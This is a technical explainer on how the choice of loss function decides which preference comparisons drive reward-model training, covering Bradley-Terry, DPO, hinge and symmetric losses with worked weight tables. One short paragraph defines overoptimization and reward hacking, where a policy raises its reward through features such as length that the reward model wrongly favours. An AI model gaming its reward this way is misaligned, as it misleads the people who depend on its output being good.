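# How the choice of loss decides which comparisons train a reward model

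## How reward models are trained on pairwise comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, a score that estimates how much people would like the response. Developers train reward models because nobody can write a formula for a helpful or well-written answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped produce chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, then uses the scores to improve a language model. Training a reward model requires a loss function, a formula that measures the error in the model's scores. The slope of this function determines how strongly each comparison changes the model. Under most losses, a comparison has little effect once the model scores the preferred response higher by a wide enough gap.

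### Preference pairs, scores and their uses

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which response an annotator preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a typical way of collecting these pairs. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and each ranking of K responses gave K(K - 1)/2 pairs, so four responses gave six pairs and nine gave 36. A pair doesn't record how much better the annotator found the preferred response, so that information is lost unless the developers also collect ratings.

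A reward model usually starts as a language model. A language model computes a vector at each position in a text, and its last layer turns that vector into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers replace this last layer with a scalar head, a linear layer with a single output. If h is the vector at the last token of the response, the score is w·h + b. Training sets the vector w and the number b, and normally adjusts the rest of the network too. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as the default architecture.

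The simplest use of the scores is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses to one prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the language model, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, normally the policy's own starting point. Without a restraint like this, the policy can start producing text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on their size, and this difference matters for the choice of loss.

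### The Bradley-Terry model and its likelihood

To get from recorded choices to scores, one needs an assumption about how the choices arise. The usual one comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who in 1952 gave every item in a contest a positive strength p and set the probability that A beats B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). Write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, divide top and bottom by e^(r_A), and the formula becomes

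P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(-(r_A - r_B))) = sigmoid(r_A - r_B).

The predicted chance that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. For a recorded pair, let the score gap d be the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, so d is negative when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. The predicted chance that people choose the preferred response is 50% when d is 0, 73% when d is 1, and 98% when d is 4. Adding the same constant to every score leaves d unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary.

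Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out what the Bradley-Terry model assumes about annotators. Each response has a fixed utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between the biases follows a logistic distribution. (A Gaussian distribution would give Thurstone's 1927 model.) They also point out that reward-modelling datasets have far fewer comparisons per item than the contests the model usually describes. In the public chatbot arena they cite, 130 language models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons, whereas a response in a reward-modelling dataset may appear in only one. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for each response, so the network has to predict the score from the text, much as Springall in 1973 predicted strengths from a linear combination of features.

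The loss now follows from maximum likelihood. Suppose the dataset holds n pairs with gaps d_1 to d_n, and treat the annotators' choices as independent. The probability that the model assigns to the whole record is the product sigmoid(d_1) × … × sigmoid(d_n), and maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters that make this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns maximizing into minimizing. Each pair then contributes

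loss(d) = -log sigmoid(d) = log(1 + e^(-d)).

This is the log-sigmoid loss, also called the logistic or Bradley-Terry loss, and it remains the standard choice for reward models.

### Pair weight and saturation

Gradient descent, the procedure behind nearly all neural-network training, moves the parameters a small step against the gradient of the loss. The loss on a pair depends on the parameters only through the gap d, so the chain rule splits its gradient in two:

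gradient of loss = -w(d) × gradient of d, where w(d) = -loss'(d).

The factor w(d) is the pair weight. The gradient of d is the direction in parameter space that widens the gap fastest, and a training step moves the model in that direction by an amount proportional to w(d). For a given pair and model state, every loss that depends only on the gap uses the same gradient of d, so these losses differ only in the pair weight.

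For the log-sigmoid loss the weight works out at

w(d) = 1 / (1 + e^d) = 1 - sigmoid(d),

which is the probability that the model currently gives to the annotator choosing the other response. A confident mistake has a weight near 1 and a confident success a weight near 0. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, write the same gradient as (sigmoid(d) - 1) times the gradient of the gap, and they show that the second factor also varies between pairs, with the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses.

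Under the log-sigmoid loss, a pair with a gap of 0 has a weight of 0.5, and a pair with a gap of 4 has a weight of 0.018. If their gap gradients are equally large, the first pair's contribution to the gradient is about 28 times as large as the second's. The second pair still takes as much computing time as before, but it hardly changes the parameters. This fall in the pair weight towards zero as the gap grows is called saturation. Under the log-sigmoid loss, it affects only well-ranked pairs, since a pair with a gap of -4 has a weight of 0.982. Some other losses also saturate for badly misranked pairs, and the linear loss never saturates. Because training averages the gradients of many pairs, a pair's influence depends on its weight relative to the rest. As a result, only a minority of the comparisons in a large dataset may have much effect on the parameters at any given moment.

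### Reward modelling as binary classification

This reasoning about weights does not depend on the Bradley-Terry assumption. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) treats reward modelling as binary classification. The two responses are the input, the annotator's choice is the label, and the difference in scores is the prediction, whose sign gives the predicted winner. Ideally, one would minimize the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a misranked pair and 0 for a correctly ranked one. But this loss is flat on both sides of a score difference of zero, so every pair has zero weight and gradient descent cannot improve the model.

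Classification theory has long dealt with this by substituting a loss that does slope. The hinge loss of support vector machines, the squared loss and the exponential loss of AdaBoost each become a reward-modelling loss when d replaces the classifier's output. Tang and colleagues require the convex losses they study to have a negative slope at d = 0, which gives a tied pair a positive weight, so that training pushes its gap in the right direction. Search-engine researchers used the same construction well before language models. Ranking support vector machines, from around 2000, applied the hinge loss to differences between document scores. RankNet, which Microsoft researchers published in 2005, trained a neural network with the log-sigmoid loss on such differences.

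Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model trained without a likelihood can still be used to optimize responses if it gets their order right, since any scoring function that preserves the true order picks the same winner from a set of samples. They call matching the preference probabilities as well "a potentially harder problem", for which a cross-entropy loss such as the log-sigmoid is "almost necessary". Their argument is sound for best-of-N sampling but less convincing for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because stretching the scores while keeping their order changes how much reward the policy can gain for each unit of penalty.

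### Accuracy, calibration and what can go wrong

Ranking accuracy is the most common measure of a reward model, and RewardBench made it standard. *RewardBench* (2024) pairs prompts from chat, safety and reasoning tasks with a chosen and a rejected response, and measures how often a reward model scores the chosen one higher. Random guessing gives 50%. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues built it partly because annotator disagreement limits accuracy on older preference test sets to between 60% and 70%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder because most tasks have one correct response among four, which lowers the random baseline to 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

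Accuracy depends only on the sign of each gap. Calibration also takes size into account, by measuring how closely the preference probabilities implied by a reward model match how often people actually prefer the response. A calibrated model would be right on about 73% of pairs with a gap of 1. A high benchmark score does not guarantee a good policy. Malik and colleagues found that results after reinforcement learning could fall substantially when the reward model and the policy came from different model families.

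Label noise means pairs whose recorded preference is the reverse of the true one. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so preference datasets must contain some noise, although some disagreement reflects real differences in taste. Sun and colleagues assume, plausibly, that annotators err more often when two responses are close in quality. In a simple Gaussian version of that assumption, only about 67% of the labels are correct when quality varies little relative to the annotators' skill.

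Overoptimization happens when training a policy further against a learned reward raises that reward but lowers true quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this by using a large "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judgment to label data for smaller reward models, then tracking both scores during optimization. One way this happens is reward hacking, where the policy raises its score through features, such as length, that the reward model wrongly rewards. Some papers, including *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), use the two terms as synonyms.

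### Direct preference optimization as a source of evidence

Much of the experimental work on preference losses trains no separate reward model at all. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised as a shortcut past both the reward model and reinforcement learning. Their derivation starts from the usual reinforcement-learning objective, the expected score minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. For a prompt x and a response y, the policy π that maximizes it is

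π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score gives

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one, the score gap becomes

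d = β × [log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) - log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))].

Putting this d into the log-sigmoid loss gives DPO, and the pair weight is 1 / (1 + e^d) as before. Rafailov and colleagues also tried removing the weight, which amounts to using a linear loss, and found that this could make the language model degenerate. SLiC and IPO also train a policy directly on preferences, but SLiC is based on the hinge loss and IPO on the squared loss. Tang and colleagues prove that the policy that globally minimizes one of these losses is also the best KL-penalized policy for a reward function that globally minimizes the same loss. This result is the main reason to treat DPO experiments as evidence about reward models. Another reason is that the pair weight is the same function of the gap in both.

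However, the correspondence holds for ideal minimizers, which real networks do not reach. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) analyses policies that cannot set the probability of every response independently, which include every practical language model. With such a policy, DPO in effect projects the true reward function onto the set of rewards the policy can express, and the result can differ from that of training a separate reward model and then applying reinforcement learning. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) stresses that DPO optimizes an advantage relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response 100 times the probability of the preferred one, and training reduces this to 10 times. The reward gap is now positive, so the pair counts as correctly ranked, but the policy is still 10 times as likely to produce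 the rejected response as the preferred one.

The two designs also differ in accuracy. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained scalar-head and DPO-style reward models from the same six language models, on the same data and with the same log-sigmoid loss. On held-out pairs from the training distribution, the scalar-head models ranked 75.2% correctly and the DPO-style models 64.6%. When the responses were paraphrased or translated, the figures were 66.5% and 60.2%. On mathematics and code, which the training data did not target, the DPO-style models did better, with 72.0% against 62.1%. They suggest that DPO-style scores depend heavily on the particular tokens in a response, so raising the score of one answer can lower the score of another that means the same. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) tests two differences between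 the designs in turn, and finds that forcing the score to be a sum over tokens lowered validation accuracy and that adding the reference model lowered it again.

In DPO, the reward gap on a pair measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model on that pair. Tang and colleagues show that the shape of the loss at large gaps therefore also controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model. A scalar-head reward model has no such reference. If a loss that saturates early does well under DPO, the benefit may come from keeping the policy close to the reference model, and a reward model trained with the same loss would not get that benefit.

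## How each loss weights a comparison by its score gap

Losses that depend only on the score gap d differ only in how the pair weight varies with d. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) sorts 33 preference-training methods by whether algebra can turn one into another. Ten of them, including DPO, reduce to a single form. IPO, which uses a squared loss, and SLiC-HF, which uses a hinge loss, fall into other classes. So some published methods differ only in notation, but changing the shape of the loss changes the method itself.

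The main losses and their weights are as follows, where m is a target gap that the developer sets.

| Loss | Formula | Pair weight w(d) | As the gap becomes large and positive | As the gap becomes large and negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | log(1 + e^(-d)) | 1 / (1 + e^d) | falls gradually to 0 | levels off at 1 |
| Hinge | max(0, m - d) | 1 if d < m, otherwise 0 | exactly 0 | stays at 1 |
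| Exponential | e^(-d) | e^(-d) | falls gradually to 0 | grows exponentially |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, m - d)^2 | 2 × max(0, m - d) | exactly 0 | grows in a straight line |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e^d) | e^d / (1 + e^d)^2 | falls gradually to 0 | falls gradually to 0 |
| Ramp | (1 - d)/2, kept between 0 and 1 | 1/2 if -1 < d < 1, otherwise 0 | exactly 0 | exactly 0 |
| Savage | 1 / (1 + e^d)^2 | 2e^d / (1 + e^d)^3 | falls gradually to 0 | falls gradually to 0 |
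| Squared | (d - m)^2 | 2(m - d) | negative and growing in size | positive and growing |
| Linear | -d | 1 | stays at 1 | stays at 1 |

Multiplying a loss by a constant multiplies every weight by that constant, much like a change of learning rate. The important quantity is the weight at one gap relative to the weight at another.

### Losses that saturate only on correctly ranked pairs

At large positive gaps, the log-sigmoid loss gives a comparison a weight close to e^(-d), where d is the gap, so each extra point of gap divides the weight by about 2.7. At large negative gaps, the loss is nearly a straight line and the weight levels off at 1, so a pair with a gap of -10 gets hardly any more weight than a pair with a gap of -4.

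*Patterning in Practice* (2026), which reweights training pairs to remove biases from reward models, measures this lopsidedness. Its method sometimes assigns a pair a negative weight, which the researchers implement by swapping the preferred and rejected responses. They show that the swap multiplies the pair's log-sigmoid gradient by -e^d, where d is the score gap before the swap. At a gap of 4, the gradient reverses direction and becomes about 55 times as large. A true negative weight of the same size would only reverse its direction.

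Under the log-sigmoid loss, a badly misranked pair has nearly twice the weight of a tied one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the correct formula but wrongly describes the gradients as largest when the two responses have similar scores. That description would fit the sigmoid loss, whose weight peaks at a tie.

The weight also depends only on the score gap the model currently predicts, not on the true difference in quality. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026), which trains policies rather than reward models, illustrates the problem with two pairs. In one, the true rewards differ by 10 and the model gives the correct preference a probability of about 50%. In the other, they differ by only 0.01 and the probability is about 8%. The log-sigmoid weights are roughly 0.5 and 0.92, so the nearly meaningless comparison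 gets more weight. The proposed remedy is to multiply each pair's loss by a function of the true reward gap, which an ordinary preference label doesn't record.

Under the hinge loss, the weight drops from 1 to exactly 0 at the margin instead of falling gradually. Every pair below the margin gets the same weight, whether the model misranks it badly or ranks it correctly by slightly too little. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) did something similar by hand when they selected training data for a family of reward models. An early version of their model already ranked most of the non-adversarial pairs in one safety dataset correctly. They reasoned that more training on such pairs would add little, so they left them out and focused on the adversarial pairs.

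When a reward model is trained with the hinge loss, the margin m has to be positive. If m is 0, a model that gives every response the same score has zero loss, because every gap is 0. In *RePO*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that the hinge loss with m = 0 is, up to scale, the convex envelope of the 0-1 loss on a bounded interval, meaning the highest convex curve that never rises above the 0-1 loss. They conclude that it keeps the 0-1 loss's optimal solutions. This holds for one pair at a time, but their 0-1 loss counts a tie as correct, so the optimal solutions include giving every response the same score. Their method searches for a margin between 0 and 1, and the positive values avoid this problem.

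On correctly ranked pairs, the exponential loss behaves much like the log-sigmoid loss. At a gap of 5, both weights are 0.0067. On misranked pairs, the exponential weight grows without limit, reaching about 22,000 at a gap of -10. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) describes this emphasis on mistakes as the key to how AdaBoost combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. But it also means a single mislabeled pair can dominate a batch.

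Tang and colleagues describe the truncated quadratic loss as a smooth approximation to the hinge. Like the hinge, it gives no weight to a pair whose score gap reaches the margin. Below the margin, it weights each pair in proportion to how far the gap falls short, so a pair that is 5 points short counts five times as much as one that is 1 point short.

### Losses that saturate on both sides

The sigmoid loss is the probability that the model gives to the other choice, not the recorded one. Its weight is that probability, which is also the log-sigmoid weight, multiplied by sigmoid(d), the probability of the recorded choice. The weight peaks at 0.25 for a tie and falls equally on both sides. For a pair with a gap of -4, sigmoid(d) is 0.018, which removes nearly all of the pair's influence. The ramp loss also discounts badly misranked pairs, but it is made of straight lines. It slopes evenly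 between gaps of -1 and 1 and is flat outside them, so a pair that the model misranks by more than 1 has no gradient, and its gap changes only when the gradients of other pairs move it.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, group the sigmoid, ramp and linear losses together as symmetric losses, for which loss(d) + loss(-d) is a constant. The symmetry has a direct consequence for the weights. Differentiating the sum gives

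w(d) = w(-d),

so a correctly ranked pair and an equally misranked one always push equally hard. If a symmetric loss saturates on well-ranked pairs, it must also saturate on badly misranked ones. The attraction of symmetric losses is their resistance to mislabelled pairs.

Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) prove in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* that a convex loss cannot saturate in this way. If the loss is convex, so is its mirror image, loss(-d). Symmetry makes the mirror image equal to a constant minus the loss, so the negative of the loss must also be convex. A loss and its negative can both be convex only if the loss is a straight line. The linear loss is therefore the only convex symmetric loss, up to scale and an added constant, and the sigmoid and ramp losses are non-convex. With these two losses, gradient descent can leave a badly misranked pair on the flat part of the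 curve even when the model could rank it correctly.

The Savage loss, the square of the sigmoid loss, also saturates on both sides but isn't symmetric. Its weight peaks at a gap of about -0.7, so it gives the most weight to pairs that the model gets slightly wrong. It isn't convex, because its slope flattens again as the gap becomes more negative, although Tang and colleagues include it in a table of convex losses.

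Giving little weight to badly misranked pairs can be reasonable, even though they are the model's worst mistakes. Liu and colleagues did something similar by hand when they chose their training data. In their internal tests, training on all the adversarial safety pairs reduced general ability more than it improved safety. They then kept only the adversarial pairs that the previous version of the model already ranked correctly, which improved safety scores with a negligible effect on overall performance. They filtered the data once, whereas a loss recalculates its weights at every step, but their result shows that the pairs a model gets wrong aren't always the best ones to train on.

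### The squared loss reverses its push

The squared loss pulls every gap towards its target, with a positive weight below the target and a negative weight above it. With a target of 1, a tied pair has a weight of 2 and a correctly ranked pair with a gap of 5 has a weight of -8, so training pushes the second pair's scores together four times as hard as it pushes the first pair's apart. Gaikwad describes the version in IPO as encouraging the gap to exceed a fixed target, and Liu and colleagues describe their "margin MSE" loss in similar terms, but both losses also shrink gaps that exceed the target.

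Close to a tie, however, the squared and log-sigmoid losses are almost the same. Tang and colleagues expand a general smooth loss around d = 0 and keep the terms up to d^2, which leaves a squared loss. For the log-sigmoid the expansion is

log(1 + e^(-d)) ≈ log 2 - d/2 + d^2/8 = (d - 2)^2/8 + constant,

a squared loss with a target of 2. Its weight is (2 - d)/4, which at a gap of 0.5 gives 0.375, compared with the exact log-sigmoid weight of 0.378. At a gap of 5 the approximation gives -0.75, while the true weight is 0.007. If most of the gaps in a dataset are small, it makes little difference which of the two losses a developer chooses.

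### One batch of five pairs under each loss

Suppose a batch contains five pairs with score gaps of -4, -0.5, 0.5, 2 and 5. The model misranks the first pair badly and the second narrowly, and ranks the third correctly by a small gap and the last two comfortably. If the gap gradients are equally large for all five pairs, each pair's share of the total weight is its share of the push on the model. These are the shares in per cent, with m = 1 for losses that have a target. For the squared loss, the total is the sum of the absolute weights, and a minus sign marks a push that narrows the gap.

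| Loss | Gap -4 | Gap -0.5 | Gap 0.5 | Gap 2 | Gap 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 47 | 30 | 18 | 6 | 0.3 |
| Hinge | 33 | 33 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Truncated quadratic | 71 | 21 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | 96 | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Sigmoid | 3 | 39 | 39 | 18 | 1 |
| Ramp | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Savage | 7 | 55 | 33 | 5 | 0.02 |
| Squared | 42 | 13 | 4 | -8 | -33 |
| Linear | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

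With the log-sigmoid loss, the two misranked pairs have about three-quarters of the total weight. The narrowly correct pair still has a real influence, and the pair with a score gap of 5 has almost none. The hinge loss gives the first three pairs equal weight, so the narrowly correct pair counts as much as the worst mistake. The exponential loss gives nearly all the weight to the worst mistake.

The sigmoid loss puts 78% of the weight on the two pairs whose scores are within half a point of a tie. The model's worst mistake gets less weight than the pair it ranks correctly by 2 points. The linear loss gives every pair the same weight, including the one with a gap of 5, where the model already gives the right choice a probability above 99%. The squared loss gives that pair the second-largest share of the weight, but it narrows the gap instead of widening it.

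The losses differ most on the pair at -4, whose weight ranges from zero to 96%. You can't tell from the gap alone whether the pair is a valuable correction or a recording error, so choosing a loss means assuming which is more common.

Losses that weight comparisons this differently can still produce similar benchmark scores. Liu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-27B reward models on about 80,000 pairs with several losses and tested them on RewardBench. The log-sigmoid loss averaged 93.8%, the hinge loss 93.3% and the squared loss 92.3%. The squared loss fell behind on the chat questions, scoring 90.2% against 95.8% for the log-sigmoid, but did slightly better on safety and reasoning. They report one figure for each loss and no spread over repeated runs, so the half-point difference between the log-sigmoid and hinge losses could easily be chance. RewardBench also counts only the sign of each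 score gap, so it may miss differences in the size of the gaps.

One loss in that comparison did much worse, averaging 87.6% overall and only 74.9% on chat. It is also the only one that doesn't depend on the gap. It is a cross-entropy loss that treats each response separately, pushing the preferred response's score above zero and the rejected response's score below it. Suppose the two scores are 6 and 3. The gap is 3, so the log-sigmoid weight is only 0.05, but the cross-entropy loss still pushes the rejected score down with a weight of 0.95. This loss probably did worse because a preference label records only which response is better for one prompt, and the loss treats it as a rating of each response on a scale shared by all prompts. It had the best safety score, 94.0%, perhaps because an absolute judgment makes more sense there.

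### What the linear loss learns

The linear loss is simple enough to solve exactly when the features are fixed. Suppose training adjusts only w and b in the scalar head's score, w·h + b, and leaves the features h alone. For pair i, let δ_i be the preferred response's features minus the rejected one's. The constant b cancels, so the gap is d_i = w·δ_i, and its gradient with respect to w is δ_i. Averaged over n pairs, the linear loss is

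L(w) = -(1/n) × (w·δ_1 + … + w·δ_n) = -w·δ_mean,

where δ_mean is the average feature difference. The gradient is -δ_mean, which doesn't contain w, so it never changes. Starting from w_0 with a learning rate of η, gradient descent reaches

w_T = w_0 + ηT × δ_mean

after T steps. As Long and Servedio point out, every step is the same, and the angle between w_T and the average difference shrinks to zero as training goes on. But the length of w_T grows for ever and the loss falls towards minus infinity, so training has no natural end.

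A constraint on the weights solves this. Van Rooyen and colleagues add a penalty of (λ/2) times the squared length of w. Setting the gradient of the penalized loss to zero gives

w = δ_mean / λ.

The strength of the penalty, λ, changes the size of the scores but never their order.

The average difference is also the average feature vector of the preferred responses minus the average for the rejected ones. So the reward model scores a response by how far it lies in the direction from the average rejected response to the average preferred one. If one feature measures length and preferred responses are longer on average, longer responses score higher, other things being equal. Pairs in which the shorter response won reduce the average length difference a little, but they get no extra weight when the model misranks them.

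*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) uses a linear loss to explain how preference tuning on weak data can improve a model. In its theoretical example, two fixed linear classifiers act as teachers and label random Gaussian inputs. A logistic-regression student learns by raising the log-probability of the first teacher's label minus that of the second teacher's. The two terms cancel when the teachers agree, and when they disagree, the gradient of this gap is plus or minus the input, whatever the student's current parameters. The average update therefore always points in the same direction, that of the difference between the two teachers' unit vectors. So the student can learn something useful from the contrast even if neither teacher is very good.

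The constant direction can also be the wrong one. Long and Servedio construct a small dataset that a linear model can classify perfectly, but training with the linear loss produces a model that misclassifies half of it. Their example applies to preference pairs if each point stands for a feature difference. Let a quarter of the pairs have the difference (1, 0), a quarter roughly (0.05, 1) and half (0.05, -0.1). The head w = (1, 0) ranks all of them correctly, with gaps of 1, 0.05 and 0.05. But the average difference is about (0.29, 0.20), and a head pointing that way gives the last group a gap of about -0.006, so the model misranks half the data. The second group pushes the head strongly along the second feature, and keeps doing so long after the model ranks that group correctly. With the log-sigmoid loss, the first two groups would contribute less to the gradient as their gaps grew, and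 the misranked half would come to dominate it.

Every label in this example is correct, so the failure comes only from the loss's lack of saturation. The example is a worst case, with numbers chosen to produce the failure. Long and Servedio cite experiments in which the linear loss reached reasonable accuracy on natural data. They find this unsurprising because, with a linear model, the loss closely resembles naive Bayes, an old method that often works adequately. In a full network the features change too, so the steps are no longer identical, but nothing in the loss makes them smaller as the score gap grows.

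### Why the unit of score matters

How soon a pair saturates depends on the unit of score. Multiplying w and b by ten multiplies every score by ten. The model ranks every pair as before, so its accuracy doesn't change, but its pair weights do. For the same five pairs, the log-sigmoid shares in per cent become:

| Scores multiplied by | Gap -4 | Gap -0.5 | Gap 0.5 | Gap 2 | Gap 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
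| 0.1 | 25 | 21 | 20 | 19 | 16 |
| 1 | 47 | 30 | 18 | 6 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 0.3 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Multiplying the scores by ten raises the narrowly correct pair's gap to 5, which puts it in the saturated region. Nearly all the weight then falls on the two misranked pairs, which count equally. Dividing the original scores by ten brings every gap close to zero, so no pair saturates and the shares are not far from the linear loss's 20% each. The sigmoid loss is even more sensitive to scale. Multiplying the scores by ten cuts the total of its five weights from 0.60 to 0.013, because almost every pair is then on a flat part of the curve. Only the linear loss has the same weights at any scale.

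Van Rooyen and colleagues prove a theorem about the small-score case. For preference pairs, it assumes that no feature difference is longer than R and that the penalty strength λ is at least R^2. The linear solution δ_mean/λ then has a length of at most R/λ, so no gap can exceed R^2/λ, which is at most 1. A hinge loss with a margin of 1 therefore never reaches its cut-off, and it has the same solution as the linear loss. They also prove that, for a broad class of smooth convex losses that includes the log-sigmoid, the direction of the solution approaches that of the linear solution as the penalty becomes stronger. Whether a loss's weights saturate in practice therefore depends on how large the scores become as well as on the loss's formula.

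Developers sometimes set the unit themselves. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025), a robotics paper, uses a baseline method that multiplies scores by a constant inside the Bradley-Terry formula. The constant is 0.5 for dexterous manipulation, 10 for a task in which a cart swings up a pole, and 3 for the other tasks. If the preferred behaviour scores 1 point higher, the model gives the wrong choice a probability of 38% with the constant 0.5, 5% with 3 and 0.005% with 10. A 1-point gap therefore leaves a pair almost fully active in dexterous manipulation but saturated in the cart task.

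If nobody fixes the unit of score, training can change it. Long and Servedio note that on data a linear model can separate perfectly, the logistic and exponential losses have no minimum, because lengthening the separating weight vector widens every gap and lowers every pair's loss. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) proves a similar result for reward models trained on graded preferences, which record how strongly annotators preferred a response. Multiplying a perfect solution by any number above 1 lowers the loss further, so without regularization no finite solution is optimal. The hinge loss, by contrast, stops falling once every gap reaches the margin. Tang and colleagues draw the same contrast between logistic regression, whose predictions keep growing towards infinity, and support vector machines, which find the boundary with the widest margin. A log-sigmoid reward model's unit of score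 therefore depends partly on its regularization and how long it trains.

### From the log-sigmoid to the hinge

As the scale grows, the log-sigmoid loss turns into a hinge loss. To see this, shift the log-sigmoid by a margin m, multiply the gap by a scale s, and divide the result by s so that the weight stays between 0 and 1:

loss(d) = (1/s) × log(1 + e^(-s(d - m))),

w(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(d - m))).

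As s grows, the weight tends to 1 for any gap below m, because the exponent goes to minus infinity, and to 0 for any gap above m, because the exponent goes to plus infinity. Only a pair exactly at the margin keeps a weight of one half. With m = 1, a tied pair has a weight of 0.73 at a scale of 1 and 0.99995 at a scale of 10. The loss differs from the hinge loss by at most (log 2)/s, which is 0.69 at a scale of 1 and 0.07 at a scale of 10. As s approaches 0, every weight tends to one half, as under a linear loss. The log-sigmoid loss therefore lies between the linear loss and the hinge loss, and the size of the scores determines which it resembles.

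Wu and colleagues prove the large-scale limit for policy training. They start from SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. SimPO multiplies the score gap by a constant, β, and applies the log-sigmoid loss with a margin. As β tends to infinity, the weight on a comparison tends to 1 if its gap is below the margin and 0 if it is above. Their method, RePO, uses these limiting weights directly. The SimPO gradient also contains a factor of β, which grows without limit, but they leave it out, arguing that adaptive optimizers such as Adam normalize the gradient's overall size.

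Their experiments fit the theory. With the margin fixed, SimPO did better on AlpacaEval 2 as β rose from 1 to 3, 5 and then 10, though the gains levelled off towards the end. In this benchmark, a language model judges responses against those of a baseline. RePO did slightly better than SimPO at SimPO's usual β of 10, with win rates of 51.1% against 49.6% for Llama-3 8B and 66.6% against 65.0% for Gemma-2 9B. At a β of 10, SimPO's weights still change gradually near the margin rather than in a step. A pair with a score gap 0.1 below the margin has a weight of 0.73, and a pair 0.1 above it has a weight of 0.27.

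A hybrid called RePO++ helps separate two effects of the step, the cut-off above the margin and the equal weights below it. It has the cut-off but keeps SimPO's graded weights below the margin. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3's win rates, adjusted for response length, were 55.6% with SimPO, 56.1% with the hybrid and 57.7% with RePO. For Gemma-2 they were 72.4%, 74.1% and 73.6%. Both versions with a cut-off beat SimPO on both models, but neither way of weighting the remaining pairs was consistently better. The differences are small, though they suggest that removing well-separated pairs mattered more than how the others were weighted.

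A reward model may not show the same gain. SimPO's scores are averages of log-probabilities, and the margins in these experiments were only 0.3 and 0.4, so without a large β most pairs would stay in the nearly linear part of the curve. A scalar head's scores are not limited in this way, because training can lengthen w until they are large enough to saturate.

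## How the weights change as training proceeds

Before training, a reward model gives the two responses in a pair nearly the same score, so most gaps are close to zero. According to *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025), developers usually fill the scalar head with random numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1/(H + 1), where H is the length of the vector h. A pair's first gap is then random, with a standard deviation equal to the distance between the two responses' vectors divided by √(H + 1). If the vectors differ by about 0.3 in a typical coordinate, most first gaps lie within 0.3 of zero, and most log-sigmoid weights lie between 0.43 and 0.57.

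When every pair's gap is zero, each loss weights all pairs equally, so the first step under each loss points in the same direction as under the linear loss. With a margin of 1, the hinge loss behaves exactly like the linear loss until some pair's gap reaches 1.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, work out this first step for a simplified model that stores a separate score for each response. If all the scores start equal, one step on the log-sigmoid loss moves each score in proportion to the response's net wins (wins minus losses). A response that won all of its 100 comparisons moves 100 times as far as one that won its only comparison.

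### Weight moves to the pairs that remain

In this example, 100 pairs have equally large gap gradients. Ninety are easy, perhaps because the rejected response is off topic, and training widens their gaps together. The gaps of the other ten stay at zero. The table shows the ten pairs' percentage of the total weight as the easy pairs' gap grows.

| Gap of the easy pairs | Log-sigmoid | Hinge (m = 1) | Sigmoid | Linear |
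|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 17 | 100 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 32 | 100 | 21 | 10 |
| 3 | 54 | 100 | 38 | 10 |
| 4 | 76 | 100 | 61 | 10 |
| 6 | 96 | 100 | 92 | 10 |

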